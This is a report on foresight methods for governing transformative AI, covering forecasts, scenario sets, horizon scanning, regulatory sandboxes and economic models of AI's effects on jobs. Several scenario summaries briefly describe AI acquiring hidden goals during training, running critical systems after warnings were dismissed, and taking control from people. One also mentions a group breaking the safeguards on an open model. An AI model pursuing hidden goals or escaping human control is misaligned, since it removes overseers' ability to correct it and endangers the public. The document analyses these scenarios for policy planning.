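# Foresight instruments for governing transformative AI: scenario modelling, regulatory sandboxes and horizon scanning

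## What are foresight instruments, and why use them for AI?

Foresight instruments are organised methods for thinking about possible futures to inform present decisions. Armed forces, energy companies and ministries used them for decades before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Four are in common use. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually presented as part of a set and without a probability. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. This is a legal arrangement, unlike the isolated computer environments that programmers also call sandboxes.

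General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Some researchers expect it to become transformative AI, with effects on the economy and society comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Officials cannot know whether that will happen, or how fast, before they write laws on employment, education or liability. The reasons go back to an older argument about technology in general.

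### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. He thought that one or both conditions usually fail. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

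Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason, which is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

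Collingridge thought early prediction was futile and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. This means keeping several options open and avoiding heavy dependence on any one technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that scholars often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument.

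Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy, keeping a technology easy to correct, requires the foresight that Collingridge gave up on. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring it. Croy thinks predictability comes in degrees, and that people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. Where knowledge is scarce, he recommends developing varied alternatives, including some that are easy to correct.

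Genus and Stirling's reading of Collingridge offers a partial answer. To avoid large mistakes, a decision-maker may only need to know about a class of similar decisions, for instance that many small production units leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. That is still a kind of prediction, so a weaker version of Croy's point holds. Some foresight is necessary, though perhaps less than a full account of what the technology will do. An instrument can therefore be useful either by predicting well or by helping people decide well when prediction fails.

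### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for general-purpose AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect. Policymakers who act early risk adopting measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to damage from AI.

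Rules based on computing power illustrate the first danger. Some governments require stricter risk management for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question, which the training figure does not include. A rule that looked reasonable when legislators drafted it can therefore no longer cover all the systems it was meant to regulate.

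Collingridge's two stages were decades apart for the car, but they overlap for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people were already using it, and that a small number of models underpinned applications in healthcare, finance and education, while economists still disagreed about its basic effects. Another difference is that companies already hold some of the missing evidence, including what data they used and what their internal tests showed. Disclosure rules could supply that evidence, and no foresight method can replace them. For the rest, Bengio and colleagues consider contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

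### Anticipatory governance

Building such planning into government is usually called anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The three components of the idea, which Guston developed around nanotechnology in the United States, are foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social and natural scientists' knowledge.

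The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, gives the term a more administrative meaning. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, quotes its 2019 definition, which concerns the systematic use of foresight throughout the machinery of government. The OECD's later framework for emerging technologies has five elements, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, apply to AI:

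- guiding values
- strategic intelligence
- stakeholder engagement
- agile regulation
- international co-operation

Forecasts, scenarios and horizon scans are part of strategic intelligence. Because sandboxes mainly let regulators learn from a trial and adjust the rules, they belong to agile regulation. Ahern places experimentation and learning alongside foresight for a similar reason, and she warns that foresight wastes resources if officials ignore it.

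### One question, four instruments

The differences are easiest to see on a single question: will AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, displace junior office workers by 2030?

A forecaster cannot answer this until someone defines "displace" and "junior" and names the data that will settle the question. A forecaster could, for example, estimate the probability that in December 2030, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the American office occupations most exposed to AI will be at least 15% below its level in late 2022. But a recession could push employment below that line even if AI had little effect, and the forecast would still count as correct. Better data would only partly solve this. Bengio and colleagues note that most studies rely on "exposure", a measure of whether AI could technically perform or assist with an occupation's tasks, because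 figures on actual use by occupation are scarce.

Scenario writers leave the question open and work out what the answer depends on. They call a factor a critical uncertainty if it matters greatly and nobody knows how it will develop. For office jobs, these include how capable AI becomes, how quickly firms adopt it and whether it creates new work for people. The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 differ in the first of these, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly complete tasks that take people several hours but need detailed instructions and review, so a firm might well keep its juniors to check the work. If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work, and it is hard to see what besides cost, law or customers' preferences would protect entry-level desk jobs. A ministry can then test a training programme against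 both cases. Perset and colleagues write that such foresight does not aim to "get the future right".

Horizon scanners look for early signs of change. Bengio and colleagues collected several possible signs, available by late 2025, that AI was affecting work. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In the United States, employment in AI-exposed jobs had declined for younger workers and held steady or risen for older ones. British firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. But two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Such early, ambiguous signs are called weak signals. They justify watching junior hiring more closely, but do not yet establish what is causing the change.

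Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to draft decisions on claims. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator lets the insurer run the agent on a limited number of real cases, with staff checking every decision. Such a trial typically lasts around six months, according to Perset and colleagues. The regulator would learn how often the agent makes mistakes, how long the checking takes and who does it. This would be direct evidence about one workplace, which the other methods cannot produce, but it would be of little use for predicting the labour market in 2030.

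| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A precisely worded question, data on past cases, forecasters' judgement | A probability that an event happens by a date | Over many questions, probabilities that do not match how often the events happen |
| Scenario set | Critical uncertainties, trends, expert views on how they interact | Several coherent futures, usually without probabilities | Events fall outside the whole set, or planners find nothing in it to test their plans against |
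| Horizon scan | News, research, incident reports, experts' tips | A list of early signs, with a judgement on each | Scanners miss something that mattered, or bury it among many signs that did not |
| Regulatory sandbox | A firm's product, a regulator's time, agreed limits | Observations of supervised use, and lessons for the rules | Customers come to harm, or the regulator learns nothing that applies beyond the trial |

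A set of scenarios can be useful even if every scenario in it proves wrong in detail, provided that it led someone to prepare for the kind of event that occurred. This makes scenarios harder to discredit or check than forecasts.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and keeping score

Whether to use a forecast or a set of scenarios depends partly on the kind of uncertainty a decision-maker faces. A life insurer faces risk, because it has good estimates of how many policyholders will die next year, though it cannot tell which ones. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how to model them.

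Economists who study AI and work disagree about whether past automation is a guide to AI's effects. Some expect displaced workers to move into new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Others expect AI to do nearly every task more cheaply than people, in which case wages and employment could fall a long way. More data on past automation would not settle this disagreement. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly treats the OECD's four AI scenarios as plausible futures to which nobody can assign probabilities, even equal ones.

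Uncertainty about a single number can also grow quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power AI developers need to reach a given performance falls about threefold each year, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold annual reduction compounds to 16-fold, and a sixfold one to almost 1,300-fold.

Forecasters give probabilities anyway, and they can be held to them. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. A second is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

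$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a pilot study reported by Bengio and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. If the speed-up does not happen, the specialists' median will have a squared error of (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 and the superforecasters' about 0.006. If it does happen, the errors will be 0.64 and about 0.85. One group will score better either way, but a single result would not show which group was the better judge, because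 events with a probability of 8% do sometimes occur. Comparing the groups' judgement takes many questions, and a forecast about 2030 cannot be scored until then. In the meantime, officials have to rely on forecasters' records on shorter-term, more ordinary questions and assume that skill carries over.

A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Suppose that junior employment falls sharply in two of ten occupations. A forecaster who gave every occupation a 20% chance of such a fall would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would not help a ministry decide where to send help. A forecaster who gave 50% to four occupations, including the two that were hit, and 0% to the other six would be equally well calibrated and much more useful. The second forecast has a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the first (lower is better).

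Forecasts and scenarios can also be used together. In the pilot study, the estimated chance of a speed-up rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. Even if a government can't estimate how likely such systems are, it can use this conditional estimate to decide what to do if they appear.

### How common the methods are in national AI strategies

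Many governments at least mention these methods. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) searched national AI strategies for eight foresight methods. They found expert panels in 80% of their sample, horizon scanning in 65% and scenario development in 55%. Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see one another's responses between rounds, appeared in 25%.

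These figures are rough, partly because the text gives the sample as 15 to 20 strategies. The accompanying list has 20, so 65% probably means 13 countries and 55% means 11. More than 60 countries had published a strategy by 2025, and Azin and Zandhessami chose theirs for variety of region and style of government, not at random. Every strategy on the list dates from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The eight methods did not include sandboxes. The percentages probably also overstate deliberate foresight, because the coders counted passages that used a technique without naming it. Under that rule, a promise to monitor emerging developments could count as horizon scanning even if nobody in the ministry was assigned to do it.

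## How is a set of AI scenarios built?

Scenario development began in military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and escalate. He wanted RAND's clients to think through events that had no precedent. Pierre Wack developed the method further at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team described futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped, so Shell's managers had already discussed such a shock when it came in 1973.

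*Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI and news, distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can we reach a given goal?). Most AI scenario sets for governments are explorative. Their authors usually combine two uncertainties in a grid, or consider many uncertainties and select among the possible combinations. A few authors instead write a single story with dated events.

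### Two uncertainties in a grid

The simplest method is to choose two critical uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and describe all four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this for work, using input from corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. Its two uncertainties are the pace of AI progress and workforce readiness, meaning how many people have the skills an AI-driven economy needs.

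| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | *Supercharged Progress*: many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly as people direct groups of AI agents | *The Age of Displacement*: firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| Incremental AI progress | *Co-Pilot Economy*: people and AI work in teams, and most industries change gradually | *Stalled Progress*: productivity grows unevenly, and the gains go to firms and places with AI expertise |

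Four futures are easy to remember, and the grid shows what each factor contributes. When AI advances fast, for example, workers' skills determine whether some displaced workers find jobs in new occupations or unemployment spikes. Factors without an axis, such as who controls AI systems and whether they are safe, have to stay in the background. The four futures also cover a narrower range than their names suggest. In Stalled Progress, the economic benefits falter but AI keeps improving, so none of the four covers a halt in the technology.

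The World Economic Forum notes that no standard global measure of AI literacy exists, so a government could not easily place itself on the readiness axis. Readiness also depends partly on policy, since the Co-Pilot Economy arises where countries invested early in training. If a ministry used this grid to test a training programme, two of the four futures would already assume that the programme had succeeded.

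The grid method also assumes that every corner describes a possible future. If no training system could keep up with very fast AI progress, the Supercharged Progress scenario would be almost impossible, but the method has no step for removing it.

### Sifting many combinations

In general morphological analysis, analysts list the factors that matter and give each one a few possible values. Each combination of one value per factor is a candidate future. The analysts then look for pairs of values that cannot occur together and delete every candidate that contains such a pair. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies this method to the future of technology on Earth. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). A language model supplied arguments, but people made the judgements.

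The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, used this method for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It combined the method with expert workshops in 2023, and more than 70 people from academia, industry and government contributed. The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For safety, one outcome was that safeguards keep pace with AI and people can interpret how models work. The other was that safeguards fall behind and organisations put AI into critical systems anyway.

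Five factors with two outcomes each produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To check them for consistency, the team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has four pairs of outcomes:

$$\binom{5}{2} \times 2 \times 2 = 40$$

If the experts had decided that very capable AI could not occur with low use, they would have removed 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, because fixing two of the five factors leaves three free. Excluding a second pair would remove up to eight more, or fewer if the two pairs overlapped. The office removed 19 combinations to get from 32 to 13. If it excluded only pairs, it must have excluded at least three, because two can remove no more than 16.

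Five factors with two values each require 40 pairwise judgements to sort only 32 combinations, though each judgement is simpler than assessing a whole combination. Judging pairs saves work on larger problems, since six factors with five values each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

Experts voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The office then wrote full narratives and replaced the two-ended outcomes, which it called unrealistically simple, with scores from 1 to 5. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, powerful open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms automate jobs with capable but narrow systems. In *AI "Wild West"*, there are many moderately capable systems, some of them built for crime. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, one system is so general that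 nobody can evaluate all its uses. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slower than many expected.

The scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, so the experts did not rule out the pair in the example above. Such judgements shape the whole set, but in its account of the method the Government Office for Science gives only the number of combinations that survived, not the pairs it excluded. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the elimination or see which exclusions were hard to decide. The office also worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence.

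### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the earlier set in June. It added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty because the earlier version had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale that runs from the lowest to the highest plausible outcome for 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability therefore means AI well beyond that of mid-2026.

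| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation | Work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles, or firms hire less |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Layoffs in technology, finance and professional services |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Stable unemployment, rising real wages |
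| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Unemployment at recession levels, weaker growth |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Unemployment above recession levels, rapid growth |

These scores, which appear at the top of each narrative's sections, are rough. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

AI has nearly identical abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks because of law, social preference and a shortage of computing power, and firms use AI mainly to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate roles outright and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies dominate the market, so much of the profit leaves the UK. A ministry with only a forecast of AI's abilities would not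 know which scenario to prepare for.

Take-Off adds a failure of control. The leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training, and by 2030 it runs critical systems because governments and companies in an arms race dismissed the warnings. The office made this scenario by merging two from 2023. It also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

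The set still lacks a scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption of very capable AI low, which would also limit job losses. A government considering strict limits on AI at work would want to examine that future.

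The office left UK policy out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own policies and see what changes. This separation is hard to maintain because the Augmented Growth scenario depends on shared safety standards among allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The UK is one of those partners, so agreeing on the standards seems to require a British decision. The office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is.

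### Two other sets compared

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis but defined its factors more precisely. It cut 25 factors to nine, each of which either happens or does not. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI R&D at least threefold. An observer could in principle check whether that had happened, which is harder to do with a capability score of 3.

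Nine such factors produce 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types and sent drafts to 20 experts, none with direct ties to the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff more likely, so it wrote both endings.

*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, describes five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. In Plateau, good training data runs short and AI settles into narrower uses. One ending is a calm period of cheap, useful tools. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model,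 uncensored versions circulate, and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks.

The Centre also checked groups of three factors, since three conditions can conflict even when any two fit together. It excluded futures that combined one developer at least a year ahead of all others, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. But the exclusion also removes futures in which a Chinese developer has that lead, which a European government might want to consider.

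The Centre made some other exclusions for reasons largely unrelated to consistency. It left out a scenario with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay small. It also dropped job loss as a core factor because it thought job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. The two UK scenarios with equally capable AI but very different labour markets suggest that this was a mistake.

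The OECD built the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) by varying only the pace of AI progress. The researchers interviewed nine technical experts, reviewed research and extended existing trends. They rated AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. They also estimated the length of the tasks AI could complete in at least half of attempts, measured by how long a human expert would need.

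| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | The growth of computer chips' power |
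| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The stalled figure implies a starting task length of two hours. Task length had been doubling about every seven months, which allows roughly eight doublings between late 2025 and mid-2030, so tasks would reach 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours. The "24 days" therefore seem to be 24-hour days. In 40-hour working weeks, 512 hours is about three months, much longer than the "roughly a month" in the accompanying narrative. These figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

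Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each trajectory because abilities may not improve together. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and capable but cannot reliably learn anything new after training. The paper's scenarios range from a plateau at 2025 levels to superintelligence. The UK set starts higher. Even its slowest scenario assumes substantial gains over 2026 levels, and by 2026 AI had already passed the level for software tasks in the OECD's stalled scenario.

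Covering such a wide range leaves less room for social detail. Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI can do and leave its effects on jobs or politics to others. The Centre covers geopolitics and the economy but deliberately omits most everyday and sector-specific disruption. The UK office advises departments to work out effects such as loneliness and job quality for themselves.

The sets are also less independent than they look, because Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, commented on the Centre's scenarios and advised on the UK revision. All three include AI that outperforms people at most mental work by 2030, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from groups with no contributor in common.

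### One dated story

Some authors skip the combinations and write forward from the present. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then about what would happen next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

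The writers first reached an ending in which companies and governments race ahead and AI takes control from people. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same starting point, in which developers slow down. Separate forecasts, including one of computing power, supported the story. The Centre for Future Generations used the computing forecast as an upper limit in its own estimates.

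Writing a scenario month by month forces authors to explain how one event leads to another. A grid can place an arms race next to automated research without showing which comes first or who decides to start it. Dates also let readers later compare the scenario with what happened.

A long scenario is improbable even if every step in it is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Similarly, the most likely year for an event can come well before the year by which its overall chance of having happened reaches 50%. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later.

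The methods can also be used together. The Centre used combinations to choose its scenarios, then wrote each one year by year. Scenarios that begin the same way share an opening until an event separates them, so readers can see which event to watch for.

### Stories from ordinary users

Experts wrote all these sets, and experts tend to notice what their professions study. Other researchers have therefore asked AI users to write scenarios. For *Anticipating Impacts*, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote short stories about harm that generative AI might do to the news. The researchers sorted the stories by theme and found that some harms appeared in one group's stories but not in another's, so a panel of developers alone would have produced a shorter list.

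In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, whether the effects were good or bad. Participants also explained which of their values were at stake. The effects they imagined varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI, so the results of such an exercise depend partly on who writes the stories.

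In a 2023 study commissioned by the UK Government Office for Science, members of the public discussed five scenarios that experts had already written. Participants put safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. Discussing finished scenarios shows how people react to the experts' concerns, but gives them less opportunity to raise concerns the experts missed.

Writing stories is a good way to collect possible effects for researchers to investigate, but it doesn't measure them well. If 30 of 119 writers mention fake news, they may be reflecting recent headlines, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem will become. The stories also don't show whether an effect that experts overlooked will matter.

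### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The UK office, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations all decided against assigning probabilities to their scenarios. The Centre considered doing so but wanted policymakers to examine every future and the decisions that could lead to it. If one scenario is labelled 60% likely, readers may ignore the rest.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare planning for AI with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The planners ask whether an event is plausible, whether it would matter and whether it would require preparation. Sarma and colleagues add that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They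 also think plans for hard scenarios often work in easier ones.

Assigning probabilities is also technically difficult, because the probabilities for a set of scenarios add up to 100% only if exactly one of them must happen. The UK scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, and Hobbs and colleagues say theirs do not cover every plausible future. The UK office also assumed no new UK policy, which it calls implausible, so any probabilities for its scenarios would apply only in that case.

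One argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that a government cannot afford to prepare fully for every future, and preparing for Take-Off could waste a great deal of money if Slow Burn arrives. Without probabilities, officials will still favour some scenarios over others when they divide a budget, and nobody will be able to check their reasoning. Teams that build scenarios also judge probability when they delete a combination as implausible, because they have decided that its probability is too low to matter, without saying how low. The OECD's experts likewise expected performance by 2030 to match Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although they considered a wider range plausible.

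The argument for withholding probabilities is weaker for individual events than for whole narratives, which are too detailed and too likely to overlap for a single number to mean much. Forecasters can estimate, for example, the chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2030, and Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how such estimates would change under different policies.

A rough estimate of a scenario's probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £20 million and would prevent £400 million of losses if mass job displacement occurred, but would achieve nothing otherwise. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of displacement is above 20/400, or 5%. If experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, the scheme would be worth funding on any of them. If they ranged from 1% to 10%, the decision would depend on which estimate was right,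 and the government would have reason to pay for better evidence before deciding.

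## How are the effects of a scenario worked out?

A finance ministry needs figures for output, wages and jobs before it can estimate how much income tax it would collect in a scenario where AI does most office work by 2030. To produce these figures, economists usually start by treating the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and asking how much cheaper AI makes them.

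### Tasks times savings

The simplest calculation is one multiplication:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The rule comes from Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how small savings in one part of an economy add up across the whole.

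Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied it to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the American economy's tasks, and assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of those within ten years. That left 4.6%. Experiments with early language models suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs. Labour accounts for only a little over half of all costs, so the average saving was 14.4%:

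$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The gain is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out the same calculation with four factors: the tasks AI can do, the portion worth automating, labour's share of costs and the gain per task. Separating them makes it easier to see which factor matters.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a faster scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If cognitive work earns 60% of all wages, AI would then perform about 30% of labour tasks.

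| Inputs | Share of tasks | Average saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every task on Acemoglu's list | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI does almost half of cognitive work | 30% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| The same, with twice the saving | 30% | 28.8% | 8.6% |

The larger share of tasks accounts for most of the difference, multiplying the gain by 6.5, while doubling the saving multiplies it by only two. Most of the increase in the share comes from dropping the 23%, which is an estimate of what is profitable rather than what AI can do. That estimate came from a study of computer-vision systems, which firms often had to build for one purpose, so it was a doubtful guide to language models even in 2024. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's two factors but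 covers more occupations and assumes more intensive use.

The multiplication works less well for large changes, because firms change what they buy. How readily they replace one task with another when prices change is the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which makes tasks complements: cheap legal research is of limited use without someone to argue the case. Suppose tasks worth 30% of costs become 75% cheaper. The simple rule gives a saving of 22.5%. With an elasticity of 0.5, and wages and the price of capital held fixed, total cost falls to

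$$\left(0.3 \times 0.25^{0.5} + 0.7\right)^2 \approx 0.72$$

of its old level, a saving of about 28%. The automated tasks also shrink from 30% of spending to about 18%, so making them cheaper still brings less and less. The tasks that people still do become the bottleneck.

### From output to jobs

Korinek and colleagues add a labour market to the task calculation. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. In their model, a scenario is a path for five quantities: the tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, the gain per task, how far it replaces or assists workers, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more inputs describe how easily the labour market adjusts.

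The model divides workers into cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. AI affects only the first group's tasks. When it takes over some of those tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers. If firms are slow to cut pay, they cut jobs instead, and the displaced workers look for work elsewhere. A software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician, for example, so unemployment rises while displaced workers search.

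In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and other workers' wages are 34% higher.

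That 34% depends heavily on Korinek and colleagues' assumption that robotics will not advance rapidly before 2030. They also leave out the fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, which could lead to further job losses. The model shows only that, given these inputs and rules, output can rise while one group of workers suffers large losses. Faster research mattered less than Korinek and colleagues expected. It adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, partly because physical tasks hold research back, though Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low.

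They then asked 10,980 American adults for their own expectations and fed the median answers into the model. GDP came out about 8% higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4% lower. This is a useful way to find out what people's beliefs imply, but it adds no evidence about AI.

### Automation moving through the tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) trace automation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that humans can. They rank tasks by difficulty, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs for each. As automation advances, a frontier moves toward the harder tasks. Either people or machines can do the tasks it has passed, but only people can do the rest.

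Each advance raises wages by making the economy more productive, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, where each one adds less value, and this lowers wages. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up, because the machines still need human work alongside them.

Let Φ be the fraction of tasks automated, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and A the level of technology. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equations for output Y and the wage w simplify to:

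$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L} \qquad\qquad w = \frac{Y^2(1-\Phi)^2}{A\,L^2}$$

They hold while Φ is below K/(K + L). Beyond that point labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine doing the same task would earn, which is A. Korinek and Suh start with A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and 60.8% of tasks automated. Putting other values into the equations gives:

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
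|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82.1% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 63% |

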